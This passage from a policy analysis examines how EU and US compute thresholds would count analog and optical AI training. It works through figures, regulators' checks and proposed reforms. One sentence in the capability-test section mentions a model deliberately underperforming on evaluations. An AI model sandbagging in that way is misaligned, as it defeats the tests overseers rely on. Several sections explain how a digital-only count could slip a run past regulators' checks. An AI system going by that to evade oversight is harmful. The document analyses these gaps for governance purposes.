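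Most of these figures are also below 10^23, the European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. Counts that low are hard to defend for a model with 200 billion parameters, because the Commission chose 10^23 as typical of models with one billion. Recital 98 of the AI Act also says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered general. A developer relying on the digital-only count would therefore probably still have the basic duties of a general-purpose model's provider.

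### A run just above the US thresholds

The equivalent-operation and digital-only counts can also fall on opposite sides of the US thresholds of 10^26, at ten times the scale of the previous example. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens gives an equivalent-operation count of 1.2×10^26. If an optical machine again computes the activation gradients, the digital-only count is 8×10^25.

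| Count | 200 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent-operation | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Digital-only, with activation gradients optical | 8×10^24 | 8×10^25 |
| Digital-only, with all matrix work analog | about 2.4×10^22 | about 2.4×10^23 |
| Conversion, two multiplication steps, outputs only | about 10^21 | about 10^22 |

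The smaller run is below the US thresholds under every counting rule. The larger run, with only its activation gradients computed optically, exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 even if the developer leaves out the optical operations, because the remaining operations total 8×10^25. A company training that model for both markets could therefore make a serious argument that it falls below California's threshold, but not that it falls below the EU's.

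The state laws contain no formula or error margin that would favor 1.2×10^26 over 8×10^25.

### What each wording allows

In the table below, "compels" means that a developer applying the text would have to use the count, "permits" means that the developer could defend the count, and "resists" means that the count fits the wording poorly. The brackets show how much confidence each reading deserves. No court or regulator has confirmed any of these interpretations.

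| Rule | Equivalent-operation | Digital-only | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definition and threshold | Permits (medium) | Permits (medium) | Permits (low) |
| EU guidance, architecture-based method | Compels (high) | Resists (high) | Resists (high) |
| EU guidance, hardware-based method | Permits (high) | Permits (low) | Resists (medium) |
| "Integer or floating-point operations" | Permits (low to medium) | Permits (high) | Resists (medium) |
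| "Computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | Permits (high) | Permits (medium) | Resists (low) |

Only the architecture-based method requires developers to count the non-digital operations, and they may choose another method. The hardware-based method might permit a digital-only count, but confidence in this reading is low because the developer would have to enter a peak speed of zero for machines that do a third of the training. If the developer measures utilisation by tokens processed, this method also gives 6PD.

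For rules that count "integer or floating-point operations", confidence in the equivalent-operation count varies by state and is highest in California, where courts must construe the act liberally. The wording in the last row is the most favorable to counting analog work, but no law in force uses it.

The purpose of the thresholds supports the equivalent-operation count in every row, while their literal wording mostly supports the digital-only count. The European Commission's guidance says it uses training compute because this single figure combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples, and is typically proportional to their product. The equivalent-operation count preserves that relationship on any hardware, whereas under a digital-only count, two models with the same number of parameters and the same training data could differ in counted compute by a factor of 500.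 This argument applies well beyond the EU.

Specialists also use FLOP when measuring optical devices, although the phrase "floating-point operation" suggests digital arithmetic. *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (2023), a review of optical computing, counts a multiply-accumulate as two FLOP in its measures for comparing optical devices with electronic ones. A developer could reply that this is only a unit for comparison. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, partly supports that reply by describing compute as the number of operations "executed by one or more chips". But an optical processor is also a chip, and the article does not specify what it means for one to execute an operation. It also says that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

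No known official statement applies a compute threshold to analog or optical training, and no scholarly work appears to have worked through such a case. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) come closest in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, arguing that compute thresholds, including the EU's, are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic hardware, brain-inspired chips that typically compute with brief electrical spikes and only when an input requires it. Regulators could therefore overlook powerful systems whose work is not counted as FLOP.

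The argument goes further than its main example supports. That example compares IBM's NorthPole chip with GPUs on a language model of 3 billion parameters. NorthPole is digital, and it was running the model, not training it, using 4-bit integers. Anyone could count its operations in the usual way, although the EU threshold might exclude them because they involve integers. The warning fits settling circuits better, because they have no unique equivalent-operation count. It seems too pessimistic for the runs in this section, since parameters and tokens determine an equivalent-operation count whatever hardware the developer uses.

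Other work mentions the problem only indirectly. Harned's law-firm commentary, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, discusses several techniques that could strain the thresholds but mentions low-power chip designs only in passing. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for limits on AI development, defines training compute through the "digital computations" that could affect a model's output. The definition allows "FLOP or other units", but the word "digital" would exclude the optical third of the example whatever the unit, which suggests that drafters can leave out analog hardware unintentionally.

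### When the choice of count changes the outcome

Let C be the equivalent-operation count, f the share of C that comes from analog or optical hardware, and T the threshold. The digital-only count is (1 − f)C. The two counts lead to different results only if C is greater than T but no greater than T/(1 − f).

When optics does a third of the work, the dispute matters only for runs between the threshold, T, and 1.5T. That range is 10^25 to 1.5×10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 to 1.5×10^26 in the three states. The upper limit rises to 3T if analog hardware does two-thirds of the work, and to 500T, or 5×10^27 operations under the EU rule, if it does 99.8 percent.

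Much larger runs fall outside these ranges unless analog hardware performs nearly all the operations. For a run of 10^27 operations, the analog share would have to be at least 90 percent to bring the digital-only count down to the US thresholds, and at least 99 percent to bring it down to the EU's. A company therefore cannot take a model of that size out of the rules by moving only one part of training to optics.

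Near the thresholds, the choice of counting rule has different consequences in the EU and the states. A model trained with 1.2×10^25 operations would probably not match the most advanced models of late 2026, so the EU's separate capability condition might not apply to it. The presumption would then depend on the count, although the Commission could still designate the model. A model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations could be close to the frontier, as Anthropic's experience with smaller runs shows. The state laws have no capability condition or power of designation, so an undercount could leave a very capable model outside the rules.

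### Checking a developer's count

Under all the rules, the developer makes the estimate, and a regulator usually sees it only afterwards, if at all. The most useful records are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which give 1.2×10^25 operations for the smaller run. In the EU, the technical documentation that the Commission can request also covers the design of the model and its training.

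An inspector should count the parameters in the model's design, not the devices that store them. Gokmen and Vlasov represent each weight with a pair of devices, one for positive values and one for negative. An inspector who counted devices as parameters and applied 6PD would get 2.4×10^25, twice the correct figure.

Chip records are less informative. If the GPUs in the partly optical run are Nvidia H100s working at half their peak speed, they would need about 4.5 million chip-hours for their 8×10^24 operations. A regulator who saw only those hours and assumed the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 percent would estimate between 3.2×10^24 and 9.6×10^24 operations. That whole range is below the EU threshold, so the regulator would have no reason to suspect from the GPU records that the equivalent-operation count is above it.

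When analog arrays do all the matrix work, GPU hours instead overstate the number of operations the GPUs execute. Ivanov and colleagues found that the small steps that make up 0.2 percent of the operations took 39 percent of the running time, because the chips spent most of that time moving data. If the same proportions held here, the GPUs would still run for 39 percent as long as in an all-digital run. A regulator who applied the all-digital run's average utilisation to those hours would estimate about 4.7×10^24 operations, nearly 200 times what the GPUs executed. Better software has probably narrowed this gap since 2020, but GPU hours remain a poor measure of such a run.

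Regulators could also look for contradictions between different estimates. In a study for the Commission's research center, Erben and colleagues note that honest hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch a digital-only count of the fully analog run, which is 500 times lower than the parameter-based estimate. In the partly optical run, the two counts differ by a factor of only 1.5, so the test would miss the omission, even though an omission that small is enough to change the outcome near the threshold.

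Combining the estimates can make matters worse. In draft measuring guidance attached to the study, Erben and colleagues suggest basing the final determination on the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans toward the smaller number. If the hardware-based estimate left out the optical machine, the result would be

2 × (1.2×10^25) × (8×10^24) / (1.2×10^25 + 8×10^24) = 9.6×10^24,

which is just below the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this step. A regulator that did would first have to make sure that both estimates covered the same work.

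Energy records could mislead a regulator even more. Gokmen and Vlasov estimate that one version of their proposed chip would perform 84 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 0.5 trillion, assuming that each chip and its share of the data center use a kilowatt. An official who converted the fully analog run's energy use into operations at the H100's rate would get about 7×10^22, which is roughly 170 times too low. The chip exists only as a design, so the real error could be much smaller.

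A check based on the finished model would avoid these problems. Loss falls predictably with training compute, so Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its performance. For analog training, this estimate would probably be too low. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues described earlier, a digital model could match the analog one with a little over half the compute. If the same penalty applied to the fully analog run, the estimate would be below 10^25 operations. That figure would be a fair indication of the model's capability, but it would not confirm the developer's count.

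Regulators might also rerun part of the training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists rerunning declared workloads among the methods for monitoring known facilities. An inspector could take a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on digital chips and compare the results with the original run. If the original run used analog hardware, the results would never match exactly, because noise and differences between devices affect every step. The inspector would need to know how large a mismatch is normal for the machine, and would probably have to get this from the developer or measure it on the same arrays.

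All these checks require the regulator to know the run took place, and efficient analog hardware could make an undeclared facility hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Completing the trillion-parameter run in 100 days would take about 28,000 H100s and 28 megawatts. Analog chips with the efficiency that Gokmen and Vlasov estimate would need only about 165 kilowatts.

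Tracking the chips would also be harder. The survey's proposed controls rely partly on the small number of companies that make essential components, such as the three that produce high-bandwidth memory. An analog array stores the weights in the same place it computes with them, so it may need little of that memory. Tracking would then have to begin with the factories that make the arrays.

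## Proposals for changing what is counted

Lawmakers could settle most disputes over analog hardware by redefining the unit used to count training compute, or avoid them by replacing training compute with a different test. Researchers have proposed both kinds of change since 2024, but in response to changes in algorithms rather than hardware.

### What the literature says about hardware

In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Heim and Koessler advise the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", so that the threshold still applies when technology changes. This is the closest the literature comes to recommending a unit that suits analog hardware. But they don't explain what counts as an operation on a machine that doesn't execute operations. They define training compute in one place as the operations a computer "needs to perform", which fits the equivalent-operation count,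 and in another as the operations "executed", which fits the digital-only count.

Their case for compute thresholds holds only if the count includes mathematical operations regardless of the hardware that performs them. They argue that a threshold is hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and algorithm, using less compute produces a less capable model. Under a digital-only count, however, a developer could lower the figure by moving work to optical hardware, leaving the model practically unchanged.

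They also argue that better hardware brings more companies above a threshold by making operations cheaper, but doesn't change what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. They therefore suspect that the AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" reflects a misunderstanding. Their argument is right for faster GPUs, but it is right for analog hardware only if the law counts equivalent operations.

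In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly. Erben and colleagues replied in 2025 that the EU can designate dangerous models below the threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to cover them all. The US state laws contain no such power. Hooker also objected that the rules don't specify how to handle low-precision formats and new architectures. Erben and colleagues replied that a hardware-based estimate stays consistent across architectures. This fails for an analog array, because someone must first assign it a peak speed.

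Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that move over time and clearer methods for measuring FLOPs. A moving threshold alone would not help with analog and optical operations, since it changes the number but not the unit.

Later work is mostly about software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training weaken the link between pretraining compute and capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a definition of training compute must answer, such as whether to count failed runs or learning after release. None of these works appears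 to discuss analog or optical processors.

### An open-ended phrase

The smallest change would be to adopt "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", the wording New York used and then dropped. No frontier-AI law in force uses this wording, but the US Treasury Department's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies does. That rule binds investors rather than AI developers. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 law-firm article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it prohibits certain investments involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notification of others above 10^23.

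The phrase would cover integer training in the EU and give regulators a sound basis for counting analog work, without requiring legislators to foresee every device. But it still leaves unclear whether a matrix multiplication is one operation or 33 million. Supporters can answer that developers already count the individual multiplications and additions, and that a regulator can confirm this in guidance, as the European Commission did with 6PD. That seems good enough for arrays that hold a model's weights, but not for circuits that learn by settling, which have no standard digital equivalent whose operations could be counted.

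A broad unit might also count physical processes that nobody regards as computation. Simulating the air flowing through a data center's cooling system, for example, would take an enormous number of operations. Even for a GPU, simulating the currents in its transistors would take far more operations than the arithmetic they carry out.

Most of these examples fail because the laws count only what a developer uses to train a model. The airflow cools the chips, but its pattern never enters the training calculation. A camera that photographs training images is a harder case, because one can describe the lens's blurring of a scene as multiplication by a matrix. A billion photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 points would add 2.2×10^21 operations by the full-matrix count given earlier for a lens. That is about 0.02 percent of the EU threshold, so even such a literal reading of the laws would rarely matter.

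Legislators could still exclude such cases by counting a physical process only when it performs a calculation that the training procedure specifies. The camera and the cooling air would then not count, and a GPU's transistors would count only for the arithmetic they carry out. The scattering material used in direct feedback alignment would count, because that procedure calls for multiplication by a random matrix.

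### A written conversion rule

A more exact option is to define the conversion. A statute could provide that, where hardware performs a calculation without executing digital operations, the developer must count the additions and multiplications that a named reference algorithm needs for the same calculation. An annex might begin like this:

| Calculation | Operations to count | Dispute it would settle |
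|---|---|---|
| Multiplying an m by n weight matrix by a vector | 2mn | Whether to count currents, conversions or nothing |
| Updating that matrix from one example | 2mn | How to count a step with no numerical output |
| Fourier transform of N points | 5N log₂ N | Whether to assume the full matrix or the fast method |
| One training example in a settling circuit | 6 per adjustable element | How many solver steps to assume |

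The last row is a convention, not a real equivalence. Two developers with the same circuit would report the same number, but a regulator would have to revise the convention if such circuits turned out to learn much more or much less per element than ordinary networks.

Any list of algorithms will become outdated, and the maker of a new device may argue that no entry covers it. The law could therefore include a fallback count, such as the fewest operations needed by any method in common use when training began.

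CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* cites as one advantage of compute definitions their direct technical relationship to hardware, which could help align them with rules on computing infrastructure. A conversion rule weakens that relationship because officials cannot measure equivalent operations directly. They could, however, time a device on a standard set of matrix multiplications and rate its speed in equivalent operations per second. That rating would also supply the figure missing from the Commission's hardware-based formula.

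Another possibility is to convert analog compute to digital by comparing results instead of arithmetic. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", the amount of training compute that would have produced the same performance without improvements in algorithms. A similar measure for hardware would be the amount of digital compute needed to produce a model as good as the analog one. It would give noisy analog hardware a lower count, which is fair, given the nearly twofold penalty in Wu and colleagues' simulations. However, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute because they could measure it only after training, and because experts disagree about which performance test to use. An error of less than a factor of two seems acceptable if it gives developers a number they can calculate before training.

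### Cost and energy

A threshold set in dollars would not require defining an operation. Erben and colleagues consider a training-cost threshold feasible but see little advantage in it, because there is no standard for which costs to include, such as salaries and experiments, and because computing gets cheaper. They estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year. At that rate, a dollar threshold that matched 10^25 operations when it was set would correspond to about 4.5×10^25 five years later.

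Analog hardware makes this problem worse, because developers would adopt it largely to save money. Suppose a third of the earlier run of 1.2×10^26 equivalent operations were done optically, at a tenth of what GPUs cost for the same calculation. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, an all-digital run would cost $84 million and the hybrid run about $59 million. The hybrid run would fall below a cost threshold of $70 million, their price for 10^26 operations. It could also fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, because only 8×10^25 of its operations would be digital. A law that covered models meeting either test might therefore not cover it.

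Regulators could lower a dollar threshold as prices fell, but they would need reliable prices for machines that few companies own. An energy threshold would also undercount efficient analog hardware. Cost and energy are more useful as supporting evidence, which is how Annex XIII of the AI Act treats them.

### Regulating developers by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that many risks, such as sabotage by employees or the theft of algorithmic secrets, don't come from a single model.

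This approach suits analog hardware well because a covered company couldn't remove a hybrid model from its safety framework by leaving out the optical operations. It might be able to do so under the state laws, where a company's size matters only after it has passed the operation count.

A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a smaller company with a powerful model. An $84 million training run is far below that threshold, and cheaper hardware would put it further below. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the $1 billion figure only as an illustration and suggest that legislators could lower it, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. They also expect frontier development to remain expensive and to involve five to ten firms in the United States. That expectation is reasonable for now, but it is weakest if analog hardware makes large training runs cheap.

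The accounting would also be open to dispute when a company designs an optical processor and trains its own models on it, because the design work might count as AI research or as ordinary chip development. But auditors are familiar with such disputes because they already have to classify research spending.

### Capability tests after a first filter

Tests of the finished model don't depend on the hardware used to train it. The Frontier Model Forum prefers thresholds based more directly on capabilities but accepts compute as a proxy until alternatives mature. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition that changes over time. Executive Order 14409 already uses classified tests of cyber capabilities for its voluntary program.

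However, a developer can't use a test to find out before training whether the law will apply. Heim and Koessler add that evaluators can easily miss a capability, and that a company could deliberately make its model underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one.

Tests also have to be clear. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize FLOP thresholds for covering harmless models, missing dangerous ones and steering developers toward designs that use fewer operations. They still want a bright line, because a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration is regularly blocking frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria.

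Heim and Koessler propose two stages. Compute determines which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results then determine which safeguards they need. This doesn't solve the counting problem, but it makes undercounting a more serious error than overcounting. Overcounting leads a company to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas undercounting may mean that nobody outside the company tests the model.

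*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registration, where including too many companies mostly means extra paperwork, but accepts that rules restricting a model's deployment need more careful criteria. This favors a generous count at the first stage, which again supports using the equivalent-operation count. The two-stage approach seems the best of the alternatives, provided the law defines the unit in the first stage.

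### Whether to legislate now

Legislators have good reasons to delay rules for counting analog and optical operations. Analog and optical training runs are far below any threshold, while distillation and synthetic data already distort compute counts. A rule written before the machines exist could also lock in a poor convention, especially for settling circuits.

On the other hand, definitions take only a few sentences, and legislators are already drafting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in August 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation and that Congress was weighing many measures of its own. No company yet has an expensive analog machine whose legal status depends on the wording, but once one does, it will have a reason to resist any change.

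Lawmakers will probably have to revise the thresholds anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Lawmakers could correct the unit of measurement in the same revision.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below a training threshold may become as powerful as one above it if it gets more compute while answering. The paper considers counting this compute toward the threshold but identifies serious problems, because the total would depend on how people use the model. If legislators counted it anyway, they would face the question of how to count analog operations much sooner, since many optical AI machines are built to run models, not to train them.

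The EU has a more immediate reason to act, because its definition may already exclude a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic on ordinary chips. An amendment that fixed this could cover analog hardware with one more clause. Analog training alone doesn't justify a separate bill, but any legislature already writing or revising a compute threshold should include the general conversion rule and let a regulator maintain the list of reference algorithms.
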